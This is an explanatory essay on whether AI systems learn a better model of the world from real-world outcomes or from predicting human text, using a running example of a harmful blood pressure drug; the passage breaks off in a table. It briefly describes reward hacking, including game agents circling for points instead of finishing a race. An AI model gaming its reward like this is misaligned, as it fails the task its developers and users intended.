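# Learning from Real-World Outcomes or from Human Text: Which Gives AI a Better Model of the World?

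## What learning from outcomes means, and how it differs from imitating people

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that learns to continue a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. They learn mostly from text people wrote, such as books, web pages, scientific papers and forum posts. Some researchers think this is a weakness, because text records what people believe, and people sometimes share the same mistaken beliefs. They would rather train AI systems on what actually happens. They hypothesize that doing this at large scale would give a system a better picture of the world than human text can, especially where human beliefs are mistaken.

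The dispute is about where the training signal comes from. Suppose a company trains a model to advise on medical treatment. Doctors everywhere prescribe a certain drug for high blood pressure. The drug does lower blood pressure, but it also slightly shortens patients' lives, and nobody has noticed.

### What each training signal measures

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(next token | preceding text), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token the writer used. If a textbook sentence begins "for high blood pressure, the first choice is", the model does well by predicting the drug the writer named, whether or not that drug helps patients. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues,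 2025) documents every stage of training an open model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of the roughly 56 days. The companies with the strongest models may divide their time differently, but Transformer's survey of rival approaches, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, also attributes most of current models' knowledge to pretraining.

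Fine-tuning on human examples uses the same training calculation on a much smaller, more carefully prepared collection of text. The company pays doctors to write good answers to patients' questions, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Both stages are imitation because they train a model to reproduce what people wrote or did.

The next signal comes from ratings, in which doctors read two pieces of advice and pick the better one. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a method in which a second network, the reward model, learns from these pairwise judgements. The adviser then goes through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Judging is often easier than writing, so the adviser may learn to give better advice than any of its raters could write. But the raters think the drug works, and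 they judge the advice before any patient has followed it, so the adviser will still lose reward for telling a patient to stop the drug.

A verifier replaces the raters with a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer or action succeeded. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual method. The model produces several candidate answers to a question, the verifier V gives each answer a a reward r = V(a) of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the passing answers more likely. For a computer program, V can run the code. In medicine, it is less obvious what V should do. *Med-RLVR* (2025) used multiple-choice medical questions, so its verifier compared the model's choice with an answer key. On questions unlike those in training, the resulting model was about eight percentage points more accurate than one fine-tuned on examples. But a verifier is only as accurate as what it checks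 against, which here was a key written by people. If they believe the blood pressure drug helps patients, the verifier rewards the model for recommending it, even if the drug doesn't help.

Outcome feedback is a training signal based on what happened, rather than on what a person said or would approve of. For the treatment adviser, it could be whether the patient was alive two years later, which is the only signal discussed so far that counts against the drug. But the choice of outcome matters. Blood pressure after six weeks is also an outcome, and using it as the signal would reward the drug every time. Scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which AI agents steering boats in a racing game learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race.

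Human text includes reports of outcomes, and a model that predicts a clinical trial report well has to learn something about what the drug did. But training on text scores the model against the sentence the researchers wrote, while training on outcomes scores it against whether the patient survived.

### Two uses of the term "world model"

A world model, in the broad sense used here, is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including what would follow from an action. Usage differs on whether it must cover actions. *World Models* (2026), an explainer on a personal blog, writes the difference in symbols. A system that only watches learns p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>≤t</sub>), the probability of the next observation given everything observed so far. A system that can plan needs p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>≤t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), which also takes into account the action a<sub>t</sub>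 it is considering. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) adds to this second kind of model an estimate of the reward and an estimate of which tasks tend to come up. For the treatment adviser, the three parts would be how a body responds to the drug, how good that response is, and which patients tend to come in.

Many companies use the term "world model" for video simulators. Google's Genie 3, for example, generates a scene from a written description, and a user or an AI agent can move around in it for a few minutes. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, objected to this usage in a talk at the World AI Conference in July 2026, reported by 胡 (Hu, 2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. He reserves "model" for a transition model, which predicts how a situation changes after an action, and he said that treating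 a model as a low-level physics simulator was extremely narrow. He gave the example of predicting whether he would be happy if he took a certain job.

Sutton's definition is more plausibly about intelligence, but the broad one is safer for weighing evidence. The broad definition counts a language model's expectations about the blood pressure drug as part of a world model, even if they are faulty, so it leaves open which training method produces the better world model.

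### The case Silver and Sutton make

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which David Silver and Sutton published in April 2025, is the best-known statement of the hypothesis. Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026 and worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea, so they have a financial stake in it as well as a reputational one.

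They divide recent AI history into an "era of human data", now running short of useful text, and a coming "era of experience", in which systems learn mostly from data they generate by acting. Their early example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned mathematics by trying out formal proofs. They expect four features to set the new systems apart:

- **Streams.** An agent learns over months or years, where a chatbot typically starts afresh with each conversation. A health agent connected to a wearable device could follow someone's sleep and activity for many months and change its advice accordingly.
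- **Grounded actions and observations.** The agent runs code, reads sensors or operates laboratory equipment as well as exchanging text with people.
- **Grounded rewards.** The reward arises from the environment and not from a human's advance judgement.
- **Planning and reasoning about experience.** The agent predicts the consequences of its own actions, and it may reason in forms quite unlike human language.

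Silver and Sutton's argument rests mostly on grounded reward, which measures an action's effects after it is taken. They contrast it with "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its effects. An agent trained on such judgements, they argue, cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. People can still supply grounded rewards. A patient who reports that a headache has gone after treatment is supplying one, while a professor of neurology who approves the prescription beforehand is not. Silver and Sutton propose that users say what they want and how satisfied they are, and that the system learn which measurements to combine into a reward, rather than maximize one fixed measure. They concede that this does not guarantee against misaligned goals.

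They argue that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without such contact with the world, they write, a model would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

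This was a thought experiment in 2025, but researchers have since built models of roughly this kind. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured its surprise in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) found a similar rise in a model trained on text up to 1913, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat across the centuries.

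Both results show ignorance of later events rather than belief in a false theory. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, comes closer to showing inherited error. Prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one invented population statistics. Silver and Sutton would predict this, but the prompt invited the topic and there was only one such sample from each model, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

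Levine and colleagues also argue that such a model could not reason its way out of the dominant view, which is harder to show. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The argument from history does not rule this out. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, so text up to 1911 already records an outcome that contradicts the dominant view. Existing period models are far too weak to attempt such a discovery. When talkie was shown examples of Python, a programming language invented some sixty years after the model's cutoff, it could write only one-line programs and make small edits to the examples.

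### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

**The ceiling claim** holds that imitation alone cannot take a model beyond what people know. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argues that discovery needs variation, evaluation and selective retention. A generative model supplies plenty of variation, but without evaluation a good new idea gets lost among the bad ones. He exempts language models that work with a verifier or a search procedure, so their successes do not refute the claim. The claim could still be false. If a hundred doctors each make different mistakes, a model of all their writing may average the mistakes away and outdo every one of them. Averaging does not remove a shared human error, a mistake that most of the people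 behind the training data make in the same way, as in the blood pressure drug example.

**The correction claim** is that learning from outcomes corrects errors that people share. This could be false even if imitation has a ceiling. The drug's harm is slight and takes years to appear, and the clinic may lose touch with the patients who did worst. A model that learned from such records might repeat the doctors' error or make a new one.

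**The scale claim** is that the correction grows as models train on more outcomes, with more computing power. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will "eclipse the scale and quality of human generated data". It is doubtful that what a model learns from outcomes in one subject will improve its understanding of another. Data on two-year survival among a million patients might show whether this drug helps patients survive, yet teach the model nothing about back surgery. In that case, outcome training would work much as clinical trials do now, fixing errors one at a time wherever somebody pays to collect the data. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't give the model a better general picture of the world.

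### Watching, acting and simulating

A model can learn from outcomes it observes or from the results of its own actions. Suppose a blood pressure drug shortens patients' lives, but frail patients tend to stop taking it because of its side effects, while robust ones stay on it. Hospital records will then show that the drug's users live longer. A model trained on those records could predict survival very accurately and would still recommend the drug. Detecting the harm requires learning what happens when the treatment changes and everything else stays the same, and the simplest way to learn that is to assign the drug at random. Learning from its own actions helps the model avoid this error only if its choice of treatment does not depend on how ill the patient already is. If it gave the drug only to robust patients, the results would be as misleading as the hospital records.

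Learning by acting is also riskier and slower than imitating people. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a panel at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an AI learn by trial and error to steer the proton beam at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One wrong move would melt the beam pipe. On the same panel, Silver recommended the method for areas where mistakes are small. Yang sees the time real actions take as the main obstacle to better agents, since training a machine learning model can take days and validating a scientific result can take months.

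Simulation is the obvious way round this. Simulating Go loses nothing, because the rules of the game are the whole world the model has to learn. But if programmers build a simulated patient from textbook physiology, they also build in the textbook's mistake about the drug, and the model can practise on that patient a billion times without discovering it. Silver and Sutton blur this point when they list readings from a materials simulator among their grounded rewards. Sutton is stricter in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he calls any simulation of the world "microscopic". In the same interview, his co-founder Khurram Javed says that agents should learn from simulators they build out of their own experience, so that they can repair a simulator when its predictions fail. Yang similarly proposes agents that practise mostly inside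 a learned world model and occasionally act in the real world to collect data and correct the model.

### The test

A model trained on outcomes might beat doctors on average for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, such as applying the standard guideline more consistently than tired people do. The hypothesis predicts that the model will do better than the best human account in the cases where that account fails, so each piece of evidence should be judged on that narrower claim. The "best human account" is the strongest guideline, theory or expert forecast available at the time, which is a higher bar than the average practitioner.

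Testing a model only on cases where the human account is wrong would make the test too easy. If guidelines cover 100 treatments and are wrong about 10, a model that contradicts every guideline gets those 10 right and the other 90 wrong. A perfect imitator of the guidelines gets 90 right and misses those 10. A model that departs from the guidelines on 12 treatments, and is right on 8 of them, scores 94, which is the sort of result that would support the hypothesis. So both the model's accuracy on the whole set and how often it is right when it disagrees with the human account matter.

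The date of the training text also matters, because once doctors have found the harm and written about it, a model can learn to advise against the drug by imitation alone. A clean test needs training text from before doctors reported the harm, which is difficult to arrange. Despite its makers' filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

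## Theory: what a model can learn by predicting human text

Arithmetic settles part of the dispute, because the pretraining loss has a known minimum.

### The loss and its minimum

Take all the writers who might continue a passage x. Let p(y | x) be the share of them who continue it with y, and let q(y | x) be the probability the model gives to that continuation. The model's average loss, called the cross-entropy, is

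L(q) = −Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how much the writers differ, and training cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' shares. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when q = p, and the ideal predictor reproduces the distribution of human text, including its falsehoods.

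Suppose 70% of writers finish the sentence "patients who take this drug live" with "longer" and 30% with "shorter", and the truth is "shorter". A model that gives "longer" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), the lowest possible. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 1.64, and further training would push it back towards 70/30. A chatbot that draws its answers at random from the 70/30 distribution will repeat the falsehood seven times in ten, and one that always picks the most likely answer will repeat it every time.

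But p(y | x) depends on x, the text that comes before. If the 30% who are right are mostly researchers who study long-term survival, then a passage that opens like one of their papers makes "shorter" more likely. The ideal predictor has to track who seems to be writing, so it may give the right answer in one context and the wrong one in another. The loss determines which answers an ideal model gives in each context, but most of the argument about a ceiling is over what the model has to compute to give them, which the loss doesn't determine.

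### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about superintelligent AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text does not limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) His reason was that predicting a text can be far harder than writing it. To write "8,633 = 89 × 97", a person only has to choose two prime numbers and multiply them. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes have a thousand digits each, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to do this, but he argued that its loss would keep falling if it did, so the training objective still rewards improvement beyond the human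 level.

Scientific papers and news stories also record outcomes that their writers may not have been able to predict. A results section, for example, reports what the researchers' instruments showed. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a newsletter post, gives a medical example. Doctors face a new disease and record their patients' histories without understanding them. In one history, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving across thousands of such histories, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

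Yudkowsky applies the argument to mistakes too. A model has to predict which errors people will make, but it need not be prone to those errors itself, just as an actress can accurately play someone's errors without being prone to them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied the same day. He agreed that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than people, but asked where a model's useful thinking comes from in practice. One can ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the story. If the second method gives better forecasts, a good part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. He expected AI to transform the world well before copying human reasoning stopped being useful to models, so he considered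 the question empirical.

He also doubted that the difficulty of the task shows much about what a model learns from it. Suppose two players of rock paper scissors each see the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing impressive, because random play does as well.

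Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but disputed his reasoning. He pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which requires a predictive model of vast numbers of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that what matters is how a system uses its limited resources. Trying to predict a person's random slips would waste them, as trying to predict lottery numbers would. Systematic errors are predictable, though, and often the most efficient way to predict them is to run the same faulty reasoning that produced them.

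For example, if doctors prescribe a blood pressure drug because they assume that lower pressure means longer life, a model can easily predict their prescriptions by making the same assumption. If the doctors are mistaken, the model could in principle play them while knowing better, like Yudkowsky's actress, but knowing better wouldn't improve its predictions of what they write. It would improve predictions only of other text, such as records of what happened to the patients.

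Yudkowsky is right that the training objective doesn't limit a model to human-level ability, but as his critics point out, we can infer little from this about what a given model will learn. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made a similar complaint about the gap between the post's title and its argument. The reviewer added that by 2024 the question had little practical importance, since developers no longer train models only to predict human text. That is true of the models people use, but the question still matters for working out which of their abilities and mistakes come from pretraining.

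### Outcomes that people wrote down

When text includes measurements, predicting what people write partly means predicting the world. In a hospital note that reads "temperature the next morning: 39.2", the nurse chose the wording, but the number depends on the patient's body and very little on the nurse's opinions. For that number, p(y | x) is roughly the distribution of temperatures among patients like this one, so a model that matches it has learned something about fevers.

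A model could learn the truth about the blood pressure drug this way even if no doctor had noticed it. Suppose the training text contains 100,000 patient histories that mention both the prescription and the date of death. A strong enough predictor would predict slightly earlier deaths for patients on the drug, because doing so lowers its loss. If the same model were asked which drug to take, in the style of a patient's question, it would still recommend this one, because the doctors who answer such questions do. Its advice would then be less accurate than its world model. To get the better answer, someone would have to ask the model to continue patient records and compare the results.

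In practice, a model can learn this way only about outcomes that someone recorded and put into the training text, and most patient histories are private. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, the loss also gives equal weight to every token, including those no reader cares about. A date of death takes up a few tokens in a history of several thousand words, so a slight shift in its predicted distribution barely changes the total loss. A model with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by learning other patterns than by learning the drug's small effect on survival. Even if the model finds a link between the drug and survival, that link may only reflect which patients doctors tend to give the drug to.

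### How a model can beat its teachers

A model can surpass the human level in a simpler way, which doesn't require the text to contain hidden outcomes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on human chess games, and the models played better than anyone in the training data.

If k players contribute equally to the data, the predictor that minimizes the loss outputs the average of their move distributions, (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(y | x), where f<sub>i</sub>(y | x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. A model that samples its moves from this average earns, in expectation, the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score.

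Lowering the temperature changes this. Temperature is a setting, τ, that developers apply when a model generates output. It usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players make the best move in some position and the rest split evenly between two bad ones. At τ = 1 the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so 47% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 about 90%. As τ approaches zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted on it.

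Zhang and colleagues trained small models (50 million weights) on games from a set of about a billion played on the website Lichess, using only games whose players were rated below a cap. The training data contained only lists of moves, without boards or rules. When moves were sampled at a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The gain came mostly from a few positions. The chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably apart from their blunders, which they make in different places.

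The model capped at 1500 showed no such gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Stronger players also chose more similar moves, which left less disagreement to average out. They add that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. It shows that a model can remove mistakes, which is useful, but removing every random mistake from 1500-level chess would not add ideas from beyond that level.

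### When the mistakes agree

The power of a majority vote depends almost entirely on whether the voters err independently. Suppose 101 writers each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If they err independently, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ<sub>k=51</sub><sup>101</sup> C(101, k) · 0.6<sup>k</sup> · 0.4<sup>101−k</sup> ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k writers are right. If all 101 copied one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time, and the other hundred writers add nothing. It doesn't take that much copying to do damage. If only 21 of them copy the same source and the other 80 think for themselves, the majority's accuracy already falls from 98% to about 71%. And if writers answer independently but a common misconception leaves each of them with only a 40% chance of being right,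 the majority is right about 2% of the time. Averaging then makes matters worse than asking one person.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how models treat random and coherent errors. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems, then measured the probability they gave the correct solution. Matching the frequencies in the text would give 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights modestly favored the correct solution, giving it 59%, but smaller models did not favor it. When the wrong solutions all followed a coherent false rule, no model of any size favored the correct solution. In a further test with models of up to about three billion weights, making the errors follow a learnable pattern lowered the correct solution's share from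 5 points above the frequency-matching level to 7 points below it.

These models are small and the mathematics is artificial, but the result is what one would expect from the loss. A false rule that people apply consistently is a regularity in their text, so a model that learns the rule predicts the text better.

A model can also learn from many teachers in ways other than majority voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an artificial world of facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write about it. In their first experiment, each expert got a random 80% of the facts wrong, yet a model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because the wrong answers were scattered. On each fact, about twenty experts gave the right answer while the other eighty each made up something different,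 so the right answer was usually the most common one.

Next they let experts specialize. If non-experts share a misconception, the majority is wrong, but a model can still learn the right answer if people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues express the condition for two experts, a and b:

E<sub>x</sub>[(r<sub>x</sub>(a) − r<sub>x</sub>(b)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r<sub>x</sub>(a) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. The model can beat both experts only if the expert who does better on a question also tends to be the one who writes about it. When there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Medicine partly meets this condition, since cardiologists write more about hearts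 than dermatologists do. The condition fails wherever the people who write most about a subject also hold most firmly to a mistake about it.

None of this helps with the blood pressure drug if no doctor has noticed the harm, but the text may still contain separate facts that together suggest it. For example, one laboratory might report that the drug raises the level of a protein, and another group might report that people with more of this protein die earlier. Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version of this, using questions that required combining facts from two experts. A model with a billion weights answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%. Combining facts in this way is the best theoretical reason to think that a model could correct a shared human error from text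 alone. However, the text must contain the necessary facts, and the task was easier than it would be in medicine because the experts in this part of the experiment made no mistakes. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Seeing and doing

To give advice, a model must accurately predict the effects of actions. P(X | Y) is the probability of X among cases where Y is observed, while P(X | do(A)) is the probability of X if someone intervenes to make A happen, regardless of what would otherwise have caused A. For example, rain is likely when people are carrying umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain.

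Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how a perfect predictor can go wrong over this distinction. There are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model watches many rounds without being told what the expert knows. Write θ for the box that holds the prize. After seeing the expert open box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize:

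P(prize | box 1) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ | box 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose for itself. It still doesn't know where the prize is, so the right calculation uses the original odds:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ) = ½

But a model that treats its own choice like the expert's will use the first formula. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and it can also happen with language. People who write "cheeseburgers are on the menu" have usually seen the menu. A model that produces the sentence by chance may then treat it as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu.

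Medical records have the same structure. If doctors give the blood pressure drug mainly to robust patients, often without writing down why, the word "prescribed" in a record is evidence that the patient was robust. When a model writes "prescribed" itself, the word is not evidence about the patient, but the model may still treat it as evidence and predict a long life.

The problem disappears when the record includes everything the expert saw. Chess records come close, since both players see the whole position and the list of moves determines it. This may be partly why the models Zhang and colleagues trained could go so easily from predicting games to playing them.

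Ortega and colleagues' analysis also weakens the case for a proposal to get more out of text. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, noted that texts often give the outcome first. A model trained on chess games that begin by naming the winner could be given "White wins" and asked for White's moves, and a good enough model might play better than any human. The same method can fail in medicine. If someone puts "the patient was alive ten years later" at the top of a record and asks for the prescription, the model infers that the patient was probably robust, and it recommends the drug because robust patients got it. But the line was added only to request a good outcome, so it gives the model false information about the patient.

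A related failure, causal confusion, occurs when an imitator learns the wrong reason for an expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from video of a human driver, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking extremely well, the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the model has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

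They also cite an earlier experiment in a video game's driving simulation. A model given the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one without it, but drove worse. It covered about 145 units of distance to the other's 269 and had nearly twice as many collisions. As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in chosen situations or by letting the model act and measuring how much reward it gets.

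More demonstrations of the same kind don't necessarily help, because the misleading signal is just as reliable in the new data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, such as robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It concludes that each case has so far needed its own fix.

*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a forum post, applies the distinction to language models. It argues that a fixed collection of text teaches P(X | Y), while a model that deals with users needs P(X | do(A)), so companies should train models on continuing interaction. The conclusion may be right, but the premise is too strong. The published result of a randomized trial is an estimate of P(survival | do(drug)), and a model that has read it can learn the drug's effect without treating anyone. Textbooks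 also state causes outright, so a model doesn't have to work out from raw data that umbrellas don't cause rain. Text is a poor guide to interventions mainly where people haven't experimented or have drawn the wrong conclusion from what they saw, and both were true of the blood pressure drug.

### Sutton's claim that language models have no world model

Sutton thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *Richard Sutton*, he says that a world model would let a system predict what would happen, whereas language models can only predict what a person would say. He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that a system would have to build a world model to emulate trillions of tokens of text, and that language models were the best world models anyone had made.

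Sutton's contrast between predicting what people will say and predicting what will happen holds for only some text. The next word in a doctor's advice depends on what the doctor believes, but the temperature a nurse writes down depends on the patient. Computer logs are an even clearer case. Many web pages include both a command that someone typed and the error message the machine printed in response. A model that predicts the message is predicting the consequence of an action, not a person's choice of words. Language models can therefore predict some of what will happen, but experiments are needed to determine how well they do it and whether they have learned the underlying rules or only a set of shortcuts.

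Patel also suggested that next-token prediction already does what Sutton asks for, since the model predicts what comes next and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, what the model should say, rather than the world's response. I think he is describing a chatbot in use. During pretraining the model takes no actions, and every token comes from outside, including the other person's half of each conversation. Tokens become the model's actions only when it starts generating text, which is when the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe can arise.

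Sutton is more convincing when he says that language models don't learn from what happens to them. Patel pointed out that a chatbot will predict a user's reply if asked to. Sutton answered that the chatbot wouldn't change if the reply turned out differently. Patel then noted that models do change course within a conversation, for instance when an approach to a mathematics problem fails. That is true, but the weights usually stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Sutton's objection is to how the model learns, though, and doesn't show that it lacks a world model. A meteorologist who could no longer form new memories could still forecast tomorrow's weather, but she wouldn't get better at it. Similarly, if a fixed model wrongly predicts that the blood pressure drug will help, it will keep making the same error with later patients.

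Pretraining has a ground truth, the writer's next token, contrary to Sutton's remaining argument that language models have none because nothing defines the right thing to say. When the text records a temperature, that token is nearly as good as the event itself, but in a claim such as "patients who take this drug live", it reflects only what the writer believed.

In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepts that nobody trains language models specifically to predict how their own actions will change the world. He argues that people who therefore deny that these models have a world model are defining the term by the process they think is needed to build one, rather than by what it can do. That seems right, and on the definition used here a language model does have a world model, with faults. Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which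 each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. This description is less helpful, because it makes the two methods sound alike by leaving out the only difference at issue, which is whether a writer or an event determines the reward. He spends most of the essay arguing that pretraining is a good starting point for learning from outcomes, which could be true even if Sutton were right about everything else.

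Sutton's account of how an agent should learn a world model brings him closer to Patel. He says in the interview that the agent learns what follows from its actions by doing things and seeing what happens, using everything it senses, and not from reward. This is also learning by prediction. Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), citing the theory that brains learn largely by predicting their next sensation. The mathematics at the start of this section also applies to an agent that predicts its sensations, except that p is now how often things happen instead of how often people write them. If 70% of doctors think the drug prolongs life but it actually shortens it, an ideal predictor of doctors' opinions learns the 70%, while an ideal predictor of how long patients live when the drug is given at random learns that those who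 get it die sooner.

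## Theory: what real outcomes can teach, and how fast

How close a real model comes to an ideal predictor of events depends on how its forecasts are scored during training and how many outcomes it is trained on.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model gives a probability q that a patient will die within two years. Let y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is (q − y)², and lower is better. The log score is y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q), and higher is better. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. If patients like this one die with probability p, the expected scores are

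Brier: p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Log: p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q)

The forecast does not affect p(1 − p) or H(p), and the other two terms are zero only when q = p. Neither formula includes human opinion. If every doctor and textbook puts the risk at 5% and it is really 10%, a model that repeats the 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0925, and a model that answers 10% has 0.09.

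Some scores that look reasonable lack this property. If training penalized the absolute difference between q and y, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p). Whenever p is below one half, this is lowest at q = 0, so the model would learn to predict a probability of zero even for a 10% risk.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events. They measured its calibration by sorting its forecasts into ten bins and comparing the forecasts in each bin with how often those events happened. A forecaster can do well on this measure and still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09, but it doesn't help doctors decide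 whom to treat. A better model gives 200 patients a 40% risk and the rest 2.5%. If 80 of the 200 die and 20 of the others, this model is also calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.0675, which is lower and therefore better. A third model that finds the same two groups but exaggerates their risks, as 80% and 5%, scores 0.10, which is worse than giving everyone 10%.

The exaggerating model could improve its score by making its forecasts less extreme, without learning anything new about medicine. Outcome training can therefore greatly improve a model's Brier score without correcting any mistaken human beliefs about the world.

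### How one score changes a long answer

Current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they give a forecast, and nobody knows which of those tokens made it good or bad. The usual training method, the policy gradient, treats them all alike. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write it as

∇J = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log π(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>) · R(y) ]

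In this formula, x is the question, y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in the model's answer, π is the probability the model gave that token, and R(y) is the score of the whole answer. Training adjusts the weights to raise J, the expected score. The term ∇ log π is the change to the weights that would make one token more likely. The same R(y) multiplies each of these changes, so a high score reinforces an answer's irrelevant asides as well as its sensible steps.

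Turtel and colleagues had their model write four answers to each question. They took the log score of each and subtracted the average of the four, which gives a number called the advantage. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the four answers end in forecasts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%:

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average over many such events |
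|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.04 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 10% | −0.35 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| 20% | +0.35 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| 40% | +1.04 | −0.29 | −0.16 |

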